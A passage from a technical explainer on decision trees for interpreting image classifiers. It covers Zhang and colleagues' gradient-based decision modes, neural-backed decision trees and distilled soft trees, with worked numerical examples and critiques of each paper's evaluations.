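where $x^{(h,w,d)}$ is the activation of filter $d$ at row $h$ and column $w$. The weights $g$ are the gradient $\partial y/\partial x$, which takes one backward pass to compute, and $b$ is whatever is left over. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) describes the same structure for whole networks. The possible inputs divide into regions, and the network is exactly linear within each region, until some ReLU switches on or off. Max pooling, average pooling and skip connections preserve this property, according to *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018). So it is only the filter loss that keeps Zhang and colleagues from using residual networks here, and the tree itself would work on them.

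The constant $b$ can make up a large part of the score. In the example it is −8 for the perched bird and −12 for the flying one, larger in magnitude than the scores. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, trace this constant to the biases inside the network. A ReLU network without biases would have $b = 0$. In contrast, the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(1-x, 0)$ outputs 1 at $x = 2$, but its gradient there is 0, so the whole output comes from the constant. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much of the bird score comes from $b$.

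The weights also apply only within the current region and can't be used to predict the weights outside it. If the perched bird's wing activation rose above 1, the second unit would switch on and the weights for head, wing and feet would change from 2, 0 and 2 to 5, 3 and 2.

### One number per filter

For a VGG-16 layer with 512 maps of 14 by 14 cells, $g$ has 100,352 entries. Zhang and colleagues reduce both $x$ and $g$ to one number per filter:

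$$\mathbf{x}^{(d)} = \frac{\text{sum of the activations in map } d}{s_d}, \qquad \mathbf{g}^{(d)} = s_d \times \text{average gradient over the cells of map } d$$

Here $s_d$ is the filter's average activation over all images and positions. It cancels when we multiply the two numbers, so it does not affect a filter's contribution, but it does affect comparisons between rationales. A filter with activations in the hundreds may change the score a lot even if its gradient is tiny, and without $s_d$ it would have little effect on the cosine similarity.

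The product $\mathbf{g}^{(d)}\mathbf{x}^{(d)}$ is the filter's total activation times its average gradient over the map. Zhang and colleagues justify this shortcut by the single activation peak that the filter loss encourages, but a single peak is a reason to use the gradient at the peak, not the average. The fully connected layers have separate weights for every position, so the gradient at the peak can differ a lot from the average. Suppose a map's only activation is 10, in a cell where the gradient is 0.5, and the gradient is 0.1 in the other 195 cells. The filter's exact contribution is 5, but the average gradient is about 0.10, so the shortcut gives about 1. Zhang and colleagues write the reduced formula as an approximation, $y \approx \mathbf{g}^\top\mathbf{x} + b$, but don't measure how close it is.

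They then divide $\mathbf{g}$, $y$ and $b$ by the length of $\mathbf{g}$, so that every rationale has length 1 and only its direction matters.

The method uses $\mathbf{g}$ as the rationale, rather than the contributions $\mathbf{g}^{(d)}\mathbf{x}^{(d)}$, because the activation measures how strongly a part appears in the photograph, while the weight measures how much the fully connected layers use it. A rationale can therefore give a large weight to a filter that didn't fire. Such a filter contributed nothing to the score, but a small activation would have changed the score.

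### What a decision mode contains

Each node $v$ of the tree covers a group of photographs $\Omega_v$ and holds a small linear model of the score:

$$h_v(\mathbf{x}_i) = \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}_i + b, \qquad \mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\alpha}\circ\bar{\mathbf{g}}$$

The vector $\bar{\mathbf{g}}$ is the direction the group shares. It is the unit vector that maximises the sum of cosine similarities with the rationales in the group. Since the rationales are also unit vectors, $\bar{\mathbf{g}}$ is their sum rescaled to length 1.

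The vector $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ contains a 1 for every filter the mode keeps and a 0 for every filter it drops. The method chooses it together with the constant $b$ by minimising

$$\frac{1}{|\Omega_v|}\sum_{i\in\Omega_v}\left(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}_i + b - y_i\right)^2 + \lambda\,\|\boldsymbol{\alpha}\|_1$$

The first term is the average squared error in predicting the network's score, and the second adds $\lambda$ for each filter kept. In the experiments, $\lambda$ is $10^{-6}$ times the square root of the group's size. For a group of 100 photographs, a filter is therefore dropped only if that raises the average squared error by less than 0.00001. Zhang and colleagues want sparse explanations that leave out insignificant filters, but they don't report how many filters the modes keep, so it is hard to tell how sparse the explanations are.

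At a leaf, there is nothing to summarise. The mode is the photograph's own rationale, with every filter kept.

### Growing the tree

The tree starts as a root with one leaf for each training photograph of the class. The algorithm then repeatedly picks two children of the root and places them under a new node, which becomes a child of the root in their place. It computes the new node's direction, filter selection and constant from all the photographs under it.

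The choice of which nodes to merge depends on an objective $E$, which is easier to read as a logarithm:

$$\log E = \sum_{i\in\Omega^+}\big[\log P(\mathbf{x}_i) - \log Q(\mathbf{x}_i)\big] - \beta\,|V|$$

$$P(\mathbf{x}_i) = \frac{\exp(\gamma\, r_i)}{\text{sum of } \exp(\gamma\, r_j) \text{ over all images } j \text{ in } \Omega}$$

$\Omega^+$ contains the photographs of the class, and $\Omega$ all the training images. $r_i$ is photograph $i$'s score from the best-matching node below the root. $P(\mathbf{x}_i)$ is therefore high when that photograph scores well above the rest. $Q$ is the same quantity for the starting tree, so it never changes. $|V|$ is the number of nodes directly below the root. Zhang and colleagues set $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma$ to one over the average score of the class's photographs.

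Each merger removes one node from $V$, which adds 1 to the objective. The merger is allowed if it lowers the total log-likelihood of the class's photographs by less than 1. With 500 photographs, an average fall of 0.001 lowers the total by 0.5, so the merger is allowed, but an average fall of 0.004 lowers it by 2, which rules the merger out. Among the allowed mergers, the algorithm picks the one with the largest net gain per photograph in the merged group. A net gain of 0.5 is 0.25 per photograph when two single photographs merge, but only 0.005 in a merged group of 100, so small groups tend to merge first. The algorithm stops when no merger improves the objective.

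This objective rewards separating the class from other images with as few modes as possible, but it doesn't reward keeping filter contributions close to those of the individual photographs. Two groups that rely on different filters can therefore merge with little penalty if the merged model still scores birds above everything else.

### Four birds

Here are invented rationales for four photographs, each of length 1:

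| Photograph | Head | Wing | Feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perched 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Perched 2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Flying 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Flying 2 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0 |

For simplicity, suppose we merge by cosine similarity, although the real algorithm merges by its objective. The perched birds merge first, with a similarity of 0.96, and then the flying birds, with 0.94. The similarities between a perched and a flying bird are all below 0.5. Adding the rationales in each pair and rescaling gives a perched mode of (0.71, 0, 0.71) and a flying mode of (0.45, 0.89, 0). If we merged all four photographs, we would get a general bird mode of (0.71, 0.55, 0.44), which gives weight to wings even for a bird whose own rationale gives them none.

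As written, the method's filter selection drops filters whose contribution varies little within the group, even if that contribution is large. Suppose the head activation is 3 in both perched photographs, the feet activations are 2 and 4, and both constants are 0. The scores are then 3.6 and 5.0. The perched mode predicts both to within 0.01 if its constant is 0.06. It predicts them equally well without the head filter if the constant rises to 2.18, because the head contributes the same 2.12 to both scores. The penalty on kept filters therefore favours dropping the head, although the head contributes more than the feet to the first score. With such a small $\lambda$, the method should only drop a large contribution when it is nearly constant.

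To explain a new photograph, the method runs the network, computes the photograph's rationale and moves down the tree from the root. At each step it chooses the child whose weights $\mathbf{w}$ have the highest cosine similarity with that rationale. Suppose a photograph of a bird about to land has the rationale (0.60, 0.48, 0.64). Its similarity is 0.88 with the perched mode and 0.70 with the flying mode, so it takes the perched branch, and the explanation leaves out the wings. Without its head filter, the perched mode would have had a similarity of only 0.64, and the photograph would have taken the flying branch (assuming the flying mode kept both of its filters).

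The tree of Zhang and colleagues is a decision tree only in a loose sense. An ordinary decision tree tests one feature at each node and arrives at a class. Some researchers train such trees to imitate a convolutional network. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) describes one such system, CNN2DT, which names the network's features with Network Dissection and trains a surrogate tree for people to explore. Zhang and colleagues' tree can't run without the network, because choosing a path requires the network's gradient. Zhang and Zhu state in their survey that the tree isn't designed for classification.

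Zhang and colleagues argue that a tree built from gradients reflects the network more directly than a tree trained to imitate it. This is true of the leaves, which contain the gradients themselves. The claim still needs evidence for the merged modes, because the experiments don't include a comparison with an imitation tree.

### From filter contributions to part contributions

For photograph $i$ and a chosen node, each filter contributes the node's weight for that filter times the filter's activation on the photograph, so $\boldsymbol{\rho}_i = \mathbf{w}\circ\mathbf{x}_i$. A matrix $\mathbf{A}$ of zeros and ones assigns each filter to one part, and summing the contributions for each part gives $\boldsymbol{\varrho}_i = \mathbf{A}\boldsymbol{\rho}_i$.

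Each step up the tree makes the explanation less specific to the photograph. The first perched bird is an example, with its folded wing now assigned an activation of 1. Its own rationale attributes 2.4 to the head and 1.2 to the feet, or 67% and 33%. The perched mode, if it keeps both filters, gives them 60% and 40%. The general bird mode gives 60% to the head, 25% to the feet and 15% to the wing.

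The percentages in the pie chart also don't show whether a part raises or lowers the bird score, because Zhang and colleagues compute each part's share from absolute values. Contributions from filters within the same part can cancel too. If one head filter contributes 3 and another −2, the head's contribution is 1.

The part names come from people or annotations, not from the network. For the thirty ILSVRC animals, Zhang and colleagues labelled the filters by hand after looking at the image regions that activate them. For Pascal VOC Part, they gave each filter the name of the annotated part closest to its regions across all the photographs of the class. For CUB200-2011, they did the same with four landmarks: the breast, forehead, nape and tail. This matching gives every filter a name, even if it doesn't detect an annotated part. On CUB200-2011, a wing filter would have to be named after one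 of the four landmarks, so those results couldn't show the difference between standing and flying birds that motivates the method.

### How closely the modes match individual photographs

Zhang and colleagues built trees for versions of AlexNet, VGG-M, VGG-S and VGG-16 that were modified to learn part-aligned filters and that each recognised a single class. The trees therefore explain these modified networks, not the ordinary ones, which were slightly more accurate.

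To evaluate a given layer of the tree, they removed all the nodes above it and attached its nodes directly to the root. The second layer contains the most general modes, just below the root. These are the averages for VGG-16 on the ILSVRC animals:

| Layer of the tree | Nodes | Fit of filter contributions | Accuracy | Score error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (The network itself) | – | – | 96.7% | – |
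| 2nd | 4.8 | 0.23 | 94.4% | 0.052 |
| 5th | 31.6 | 0.30 | 89.0% | 0.064 |
| 10th | 69.1 | 0.36 | 88.7% | 0.063 |
| 50th | 236.5 | 0.52 | 88.6% | 0.049 |
| 100th | 402.1 | 0.65 | 88.7% | 0.034 |
| Leaves | one per photograph | 1.00 | 87.8% | 0.00 |

The second layer averages only 3.8 nodes on Pascal VOC Part and 5.0 on CUB200-2011. Further down, the trees are lopsided. They add only three or four nodes per layer after the tenth, whereas a balanced tree would double its nodes at every layer. Most splits at that depth therefore probably separate a single photograph from a larger group.

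The fit compares a node's filter contributions $\boldsymbol{\rho}_i$ with $\mathbf{t}_i = \mathbf{g}_i\circ\mathbf{x}_i$, the contributions according to the photograph's own rationale. Zhang and colleagues describe it as an intersection over union. The printed formula gives the ratio for one filter and leaves out how to combine the filters, but the natural reading is

$$\text{fit}_i = \frac{\sum_d \min\big(\hat\rho_i^{(d)},\,|t_i^{(d)}|\big)}{\sum_d \max\big(\hat\rho_i^{(d)},\,|t_i^{(d)}|\big)}$$

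where $\hat\rho_i^{(d)}$ is the size of the node's contribution if it has the same sign as $t_i^{(d)}$, and 0 otherwise. For the first perched bird and the perched mode, the smaller numbers are 2.12 and 1.2, the larger ones are 2.4 and 1.41, and the fit is 3.32/3.81, or 0.87.

The real second-layer modes do far worse. With VGG-16, the fit is 0.23 on the ILSVRC animals, 0.22 on Pascal VOC Part and 0.21 on CUB200-2011. The other three networks reach 0.33 to 0.47. A mode that got every filter's sign right but every size wrong by a factor of four would score 0.25, slightly better than the VGG-16 modes.

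Even these figures somewhat overstate how well the two vectors match. Both contain the same activations, so a filter with zero activation in a photograph contributes 0 to both, whatever the node's weights are. If a node gives a filter's contribution the wrong sign, a large contribution is penalized no more than a small one. A baseline with shuffled weights would show how much of the 0.23 comes from the shared activations, but the paper doesn't include one.

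The fit at the leaves is 1.00 by construction, because a leaf's weights are the photograph's own rationale. It must have been measured on the photographs used to build the tree, since a new photograph has no leaf of its own and would almost never match one exactly. There is no corresponding figure for new photographs.

Zhang and colleagues are most interested in the general modes near the root, because those summarise the network's behaviour in a few compact explanations. These modes are the easiest to read but fit worst, because a mode shared by hundreds of photographs averages out the differences between their rationales and may also drop filters.

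The second layer nevertheless predicts the network's score fairly well. The score error is the average absolute difference between the tree's score and the network's, divided by the range of scores over all the training images. It is 0.052 in the second layer, lower than in the fifth or tenth, even though the filter contributions fit better in those layers. A mode can get the score right with the wrong contributions, because overestimates and underestimates cancel in the sum and the fitted constant offsets whatever error remains in common. The range also includes images that aren't of birds, so if the network separates these well from birds, the range is much wider than the spread of scores among birds alone. A model that gave every bird the same score might therefore have a low error too.

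### Why accuracy falls towards the leaves

The leaves are the least accurate layer of the tree in all nine combinations of network and dataset, even though they reproduce the network's score perfectly for every bird in the tree. Zhang and colleagues explain that the method looks for common modes among photographs of one class and ignores negative images, whereas a classifier learns to distinguish that class from negative images.

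A photograph of a chair, for instance, has no leaf, so the tree gives it the weights and constant of the bird with the most similar rationale. The resulting score may bear little relation to the network's score for the chair. No node's weights depend on negative images, so nothing corrects such errors.

This doesn't explain why the second layer was the most accurate layer of the tree in eight of the nine combinations. One likely reason is that the negative images influence which nodes merge, because they appear in the objective through the denominator of $P(\mathbf{x}_i)$. All of those merges shape the second layer, whereas the leaves are formed before any merging.

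Accuracy is a poor measure of how faithful the tree is to the network, because a perfect explanation would also reproduce the network's mistakes. With VGG-M, the tree's second layer was more accurate than the network on both datasets, at 95.7% against 94.2% on Pascal VOC Part and 97.2% against 96.0% on CUB200-2011. The paper doesn't report how often the tree and the network agree, which would have been more informative.

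### Checking contributions by removing filters

The fit only tests whether a mode agrees with a photograph's own gradient. In a second test, Zhang and colleagues checked part contributions against an intervention. They set the activations of all the filters for a part to zero and took the resulting drop in the network's score as the part's true contribution $\varrho^*$.

A feature's contribution by gradient and the effect of removing it can differ even for a single photograph. In the small network at the start, the perched bird's head has a weight of 2 and an activation of 3, so its contribution by gradient is 6. Removing the head turns off the only active unit, which lowers the score from 2 to 0, so the effect of removal is only 2. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) give the general relation in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*: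 the effect of removing a feature equals its value times its *average* gradient as that value falls to zero. Here the gradient is 2 until the head activation falls to 2, and 0 from there on, which averages 2/3, and 3 × 2/3 = 2. For a purely linear model, the two measures are the same.

Researchers who study language models use the same gradient shortcut, which they call attribution patching, to estimate the effect of replacing a component's activation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) finds that the errors come mainly from how the rest of the network responds to the change. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. The paper's correction estimates the whole network's curvature with one more backward pass. In a ReLU network the curvature is zero within each linear region, so a single correction would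 add nothing. Recomputing the gradient at several points on the way to zero, as the paper's multi-step version does, should help.

The tree's part contributions look accurate on this test. On CUB200-2011, the second-layer errors, as fractions of the average score, were 0.028 for the breast, 0.013 for the nape, 0.005 for the tail and 0.004 for the forehead. The average error over the four parts was 0.013, and it fell to 0.009 by the fiftieth layer.

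However, the printed formula for the error is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_I[\varrho_i - \varrho_i^*]}{\mathbb{E}_I[y]}$$

which averages signed differences. Suppose the average score is 10, and the tree overestimates the head's contribution by 2 in half the photographs and underestimates it by 2 in the other half. The error is 0 by this formula, but 0.2 if we average absolute differences. All the published errors are positive, so Zhang and colleagues may have taken absolute values at some stage. If they did so only after averaging, the cancellation remains.

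The errors are also hard to judge because they are fractions of the total score, and the paper doesn't list the parts' true contributions for comparison. In its illustration of the method, single filters contribute around 1% or 2%. If the tail contributes 0.5% of the score, a tree that ignored it would have an error of 0.005, which is the published figure. Individual filters' errors can also cancel when many filters are summed for each part, so a part's error can be low even with a filter fit of around 0.2.

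Zhang and colleagues describe the tree as an approximate explanation of the network rather than an accurate reconstruction. They say the filter loss ties each filter to a part only roughly, so a filter may respond to something unrelated in a few difficult images, and each mode leaves out filters to stay sparse. The averaged gradients and shared directions are also approximations, and the low fit in the second layer suggests that the shared directions matter a good deal.

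### Do general modes still identify the important filters?

A decision mode could give the wrong size for most contributions and still rank the right filters highest. Zhang and colleagues don't test this, but Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) do in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, a later paper with a similar aim. They compute how relevant each filter is to the prediction for every training photograph of a class, then cluster the photographs. The centre of each cluster is a prototype, which plays much the same role as a decision mode. They use ordinary networks, build no tree and choose the number of prototypes in advance.

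In their removal test, Dreyer and colleagues take a photograph, find its nearest prototype and switch off filters one after another, starting with the highest in the prototype's ranking. The faster the class score falls, the better the ranking reflects which filters matter. On 20 ImageNet classes, using more prototypes did not significantly improve the result. It helped with the first few filters removed, as one would expect from prototypes closer to the photograph, but using fewer worked better for the later ones. Using more prototypes also made the clusters less stable when the researchers changed the training photographs.

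This evidence comes from different networks and a different measure of relevance, so it can't show that the second-layer modes of Zhang and colleagues rank filters correctly. But it does mean a fit of 0.23 isn't enough reason to dismiss the modes. A coarse summary may pick out the filters a whole group depends on even if it divides up one photograph's score poorly.

Such summaries can also reveal evidence that nobody intended the network to use. For the ImageNet class "carton", the filter most characteristic of the prototype detected a Chinese watermark on the photographs. Dreyer and colleagues also found a cluster of cartons with cats inside, where the network used features of the cats to recognise the carton. When they used more prototypes, these photographs got their own prototype. Zhang and colleagues' part names could not describe either finding, because their method assigns every filter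 to a part of the object.

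## A tree of classes built from the final layer's weights

*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) builds a tree that sorts classes, whereas the decision modes of Zhang and colleagues sort the photographs of a single class. It turns a trained classifier into a tree with one class at each leaf. The tree makes predictions by sending an image from the root along one branch after another until it reaches a class. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues call it a neural-backed decision tree because the network still computes the image's features and its final layer supplies the weights for every branch.

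The method needs a network that ends in a single fully connected layer, as residual networks and most later classifiers do. The score for class $i$ is then $w_i \cdot x$ plus a bias, where $x$ has one entry per filter. The weights $w_i$ are the same for every image, so the method doesn't need a separate rationale for each one.

### Clustering the classes

Wan and colleagues scale each class's weight vector to length 1, then use agglomerative clustering to build a tree they call the induced hierarchy. Each leaf keeps its class's original weight vector, and each inner node gets the average of the vectors of all the classes below it. *HCL-FF* (2026), a later training method that reuses the procedure, uses Ward linkage, which at each step merges the two groups that least increase the total squared distance between the vectors and their group's average.

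Suppose a network has three filters and four classes:

| Class | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Car | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Plane | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Cat and dog have a cosine similarity of 8/10, or 0.80, so they merge first. Car and plane merge next, at 0.71. The similarity between an animal and a vehicle is never above 0.22, so the two pairs merge only at the root. The animal node gets the vector (3, 0, 0) and the vehicle node gets (0, 2.5, 1).

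### What a branch compares

At a node with two children, whose vectors are $n_a$ and $n_b$, the tree applies a softmax to the products $n_a \cdot x$ and $n_b \cdot x$. Leaving out the biases, the probability of taking branch $a$ is

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{n_a\cdot x}}{e^{n_a\cdot x}+e^{n_b\cdot x}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(n_a-n_b)\cdot x}} = \sigma\big((n_a-n_b)\cdot x\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The branch depends only on the difference between the two vectors, and each filter adds its entry in $n_a - n_b$ times its activation. If the filters have activations of similar size, the largest entries in the difference therefore identify the filters that decide the branch.

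At the root of the example, the animal weights minus the vehicle weights are (3, −2.5, −1). Filter 1 is therefore evidence for an animal, and filters 2 and 3 are evidence for a vehicle, with filter 3 the weaker of the two. The cat weights minus the dog weights are (0, 0, 2), so only filter 3 matters at that node. An image with activations of 2, 0.5 and 1 scores 6 − 1.25 − 1 = 3.75 at the root, which gives the animal branch a probability of 0.98. It scores 2 at the next node, which gives cat a probability of 0.88.

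The tree shows which filters decide each branch, but not what those filters detect. For example, it can show that the network preferred "cat" to "dog" because of filter 3, but we can explain that choice in words only if filter 3 is interpretable. If it is a mixed filter, like the one for legs and car fronts, there may be no short description of what it detects.

Part-aligned filters could supply words to describe the tree, but they might make the tree itself worse. The filter loss assigns each filter to one class. The more each class relies on its own filters, the closer the similarities between classes get to zero, which would leave the clustering little basis for grouping them. Wan and colleagues didn't try combining the two methods.

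### Hard and soft inference

Wan and colleagues use the tree in two ways. Hard inference takes the more probable branch at every node until it reaches a leaf. Soft inference multiplies the branch probabilities along the path to each leaf and picks the leaf with the highest product. For the image above, the product for cat is 0.98 × 0.88 = 0.86.

If every class sat directly below the root, both kinds of inference would give the same answer as the original network. Inner nodes can change the answer because they compare averages. For example, an image with activations of 0.9, 1 and 0.1 has class scores of 3.0 for car, 2.8 for cat, 2.6 for dog and 2.2 for plane, so the original network predicts "car". But the low score for plane reduces the vehicles' average to 2.6, below the animals' 2.7, so hard inference takes the animal branch and ends at "cat".

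*A Survey of Neural Trees* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a general weakness of trees with hard branches, which cannot recover after taking a wrong branch. Soft inference avoids the problem here. The probabilities at the root are nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.48, while car is clearly ahead of plane, so car ends up with a probability of 0.33 and cat with 0.29.

### Training the network to follow the tree

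Averaging should do more damage when there are more classes. Suppose the root splits 100 classes in half. A class whose score is 10 points above all the others raises its half's average by only 0.2, and a little noise in the other 99 scores can cancel that. Ordinary training only separates the individual classes, so nothing in it keeps these averages apart.

Wan and colleagues therefore train the network further, or from scratch, with a second term in the loss. This is the tree supervision loss:

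$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(y,\tilde y) + \omega\,\text{CE}(y,\tilde y^{\text{tree}})$$

Here $\tilde y$ is the ordinary prediction and $\tilde y^{\text{tree}}$ holds the leaf probabilities from soft inference. The weight $\omega$ is 1 for the CIFAR datasets and 10 for TinyImageNet and ImageNet. The tree's shape stays fixed during this training.

These are the results for ResNet18 with soft inference:

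| Dataset | Classes | Original network | Tree without the loss | Tree with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.97% | 94.38% | 94.82% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.92% | 61.93% | 77.09% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 64.13% | 45.51% | 63.77% |

Without the loss, the tree is 0.6 points less accurate than the original network with ten classes, 14 points less with a hundred and almost 19 with two hundred, which fits the argument about averages. Adding the loss nearly closes this gap, and on CIFAR-100 the tree beats the original network. Hard inference is somewhat less accurate, at 74.29% on CIFAR-100 and 61.60% on TinyImageNet.

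Wan and colleagues also tried a hard version of the loss, with a separate term for each node. The soft version gave higher accuracy with both soft and hard inference, although the hard version should suit hard inference better.

The middle column matters most for explaining an existing network. On CIFAR-100, a tree laid over such a network is 14 points less accurate than the network itself, so it can't be a close description of how that network decides. The tree with 77.09% accuracy describes its own decisions exactly, at least from the features onwards, but Wan and colleagues trained its network to follow the tree.

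Larger networks also lose little or no accuracy. With WideResNet28x10, the tree scored 82.97% on CIFAR-100, against 82.09% for the original network. With an EfficientNet, it scored 76.60% on ImageNet, against 77.23%. The best earlier tree-based method that Wan and colleagues list for ImageNet, Network of Experts, scored 61.29%. They describe that system as competitive with networks from before ResNet, so much of the 15-point gap probably comes from building the tree on a better network.

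### Does it matter which tree?

Wan and colleagues compared the induced hierarchy with two others. One came from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. The other was built the way decision trees usually are, by choosing the splits with the highest information gain, meaning those that most reduce uncertainty about the class. The induced hierarchy gave the most accurate trees.

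A random tree would be a more informative comparison, because if a network could learn to follow one almost as well as the induced hierarchy, high accuracy would be weak evidence that the hierarchy reflects how the network had organised its classes. Wan and colleagues' code documentation, *Neural-Backed Decision Trees*, includes an option for generating random hierarchies but reports no accuracy for it.

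The most direct evidence comes from *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026), which compared a random tree, a tree built from classifier weights and a tree built from image embeddings. The random tree performed worst, but the image encoder was frozen. Tree supervision changes the encoder's features, which might let them adapt to a bad tree.

Studies that use class hierarchies in other ways disagree about how much the choice matters:

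- *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) uses losses that penalise a wrong answer less if it is close to the right one in a hierarchy. With a random hierarchy, the mistakes were worse by that measure, yet for several settings the network made *fewer* mistakes than with the real hierarchy.
- *Leveraging Hierarchical Structures for Few-Shot Musical Instrument Recognition* (2021) reports a test of ten random trees of instruments. The best was about as accurate as an expert taxonomy, and the worst did significantly worse than using no tree.
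- *SEAL* (2025) reports a much larger effect in a task where the system must also discover new classes. Accuracy on bird species fell from 66.2% to 30.3% when random labels replaced the true coarse groups.

A good control for the induced hierarchy would keep the tree's shape and shuffle only the classes. *Inducing a hierarchy for multi-class classification problems* (2021) uses nearly this design, pairing each induced hierarchy with a random one that has the same cluster structure, but its classifiers are forests of decision trees. For a neural-backed tree, the comparison would be more informative before tree supervision, because the network hasn't yet adapted to the tree.

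Treating the induced hierarchy as the network's own also raises a mathematical problem. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes all the scores for an image by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. But it changes the angles between the weight vectors, which can change the tree. In the four-class example, subtracting 3 from every class's weight for filter 1 turns cat into (0, 0, 1) and dog into (0, 0, −1), with a similarity of −1. Car and plane now merge first, cat joins them, and dog is left on its own.

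In practice, weight decay limits this by favouring the smallest of the shifted versions of the weights, the one whose class vectors average to zero. But weight decay is a training choice, and the predictions alone don't determine the tree.

### Names for the nodes

Wan and colleagues label each inner node with the most specific WordNet term that covers all the classes below it. For a photograph of a cat, their documentation shows the path as animal (99.47%), chordate (99.20%), carnivore (99.42%) and cat (99.86%).

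The labels that make this read like a chain of reasoning come from the list of classes, not from the features. If the root separated CIFAR-10's animals from its vehicles by the colour of the background, the branches would still get the WordNet labels "animal" and "vehicle".

Wan and colleagues treat a node's label as a hypothesis. To test it, they collect images of classes that the network never saw in training and count how many take the branch that the label predicts. For the animal-vehicle node of a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, 80% to 95% of the images from unseen CIFAR-100 classes took the predicted branch, so what the node learned extends beyond the ten training classes.

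A node in the tree may still not represent what its label suggests. When Wan and colleagues ran photographs of seashores through the tree, 88% ended up in the group they describe as vehicles with a blue context, mostly as ships. The pictures contained no vehicles, so the network was evidently using the water. Most of the unseen vehicles and animals in CIFAR-100 also appear against typical backgrounds, so testing on them can't fully separate the object from its surroundings.

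The branch probabilities need similar caution because each branch compares only the options below it. The documentation includes a photograph of a bear, which isn't one of CIFAR-10's classes. The tree correctly classifies it as an animal, a chordate and a carnivore, then chooses "dog" with a probability of 99.22%. That probability means that dog fits much better than the alternative, not that the animal looks much like a dog.

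Some induced hierarchies make no obvious sense. A small ResNet10 with 93.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 produced a tree that groups aeroplane, cat and frog, while a WideResNet with 97.62% accuracy produced one that separates all the animals from all the vehicles. Wan and colleagues conclude that more accurate networks have more sensible trees. That's plausible, but the evidence is two networks that also differ in size. The odd tree might also describe ResNet10 correctly, if that network uses similar features for the three classes.

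### Do the explanations help people?

Wan and colleagues ran three surveys on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They compared the tree's decisions with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the prediction.

In one survey, each participant saw three images and had to find the one the model had misclassified, without seeing the final prediction. Participants found 237 of 600 errors with the tree's intermediate decisions and 87 of 600 with saliency maps.

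People with the tree scored 39.5%, modestly better than the 33.3% expected from guessing among three images, while people with saliency maps did far worse than guessing. The tree's score was almost three times as high, but most of that difference comes from how badly the saliency maps misled people. Part of the tree's low score is due to the study's design, because participants couldn't see the last branch, where Wan and colleagues note that about 37% of the tree's errors happen.

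The comparison also gave the two groups different information. A path such as "animal, mammal" reveals most of the prediction, so people can easily see that it's wrong when the picture shows a lorry. A saliency map shows only which parts of the image influenced the prediction. Adding up an ordinary network's probabilities for all the animals would give the same kind of coarse label without a tree. So the result is stronger evidence for showing people coarse labels than for using the tree to produce them.

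A second survey used images so blurred that unaided participants identified only 163 of 600. Other participants saw each blurred image with two conflicting answers, one from the tree, shown with its path, and one from the original network, shown with a saliency map. The tree was right in 30% of cases, the network in another 30%, and neither in the remaining 40%.

People gave the tree's answer 52% of the time and the network's answer 28% of the time, although the two models were equally accurate on these images. Wan and colleagues present this as an improvement in trust, but the path made the tree's answers more persuasive without making them more likely to be right.

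The overall score suggests some judgement. People got 255 of 600 right, or 42.5%, while always following either model would have given 30%. If those who rejected both answers were right about as often as unaided participants, then those who followed a model picked a correct answer almost half the time. They may have used the paths to decide which model to believe, or they may have seen enough in the blurred picture to choose between two suggestions. The survey can't distinguish these possibilities because it had no condition that showed the two answers without explanations.

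The third survey asked people which of two "experts" they trusted more when the tree and the network gave the same answer. Of the 374 who chose one, 65.9% chose the tree. On images that both models had got wrong, the figure rose to 73.5%. An explanation that helped people understand the model should have made them *more* suspicious of its errors, so this looks more like misplaced trust than understanding. (In fairness, both experts were wrong on those images, and the question didn't let people mark down the answer itself.)

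### Distilling a network into a tree instead

A neural-backed tree keeps the network's features and replaces only the last step, whereas *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) replaces the whole network with a tree. Each inner node has a filter $w$ as large as the input image, and the probability of going right is $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $x$ is now the pixels. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. Frosst and Hinton train the tree by distillation, using a mixture of the true labels and the network's predictions.

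On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a tree of depth 8 reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the labels alone and 96.76% with distillation, while the network reached 99.21%. The splits are much easier to inspect than those of Wan and colleagues, because each filter is a picture. At one node that separates 3s from 8s, the filter responds to the two areas that would turn a 3 into an 8 if filled in.

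This works because handwritten digits are centred and simple. A single pixel template can't recognise a cat in different positions, which is the problem convolutional layers solve. The distilled tree imitates the network's outputs but doesn't explain how the network produces them. Frosst and Hinton say the tree works in a completely different way, and they propose using it in place of the network when explanations matter more than accuracy.

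### Later tree classifiers

The derivation for a binary branch uses only the final layer, so it also applies to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Their final features are harder to name, though, because an entry of $x$ doesn't come from a filter whose feature map can be laid over the image. An entry can also be negative, in which case it supports the opposite branch from the one its weight suggests.

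Wang and Paschke deal with unnamed features by writing each branch in terms of concepts. They use CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared space, so that a photograph lies close to a phrase that describes it. They average the image vectors of each class and cluster these averages into a tree. A language model suggests visual concepts for each class, and the method selects a small set for every node. With $\tilde z$ as the image's vector, $C_v$ as the concepts' text vectors and $W_v$ as the learned weights, the branch probabilities are

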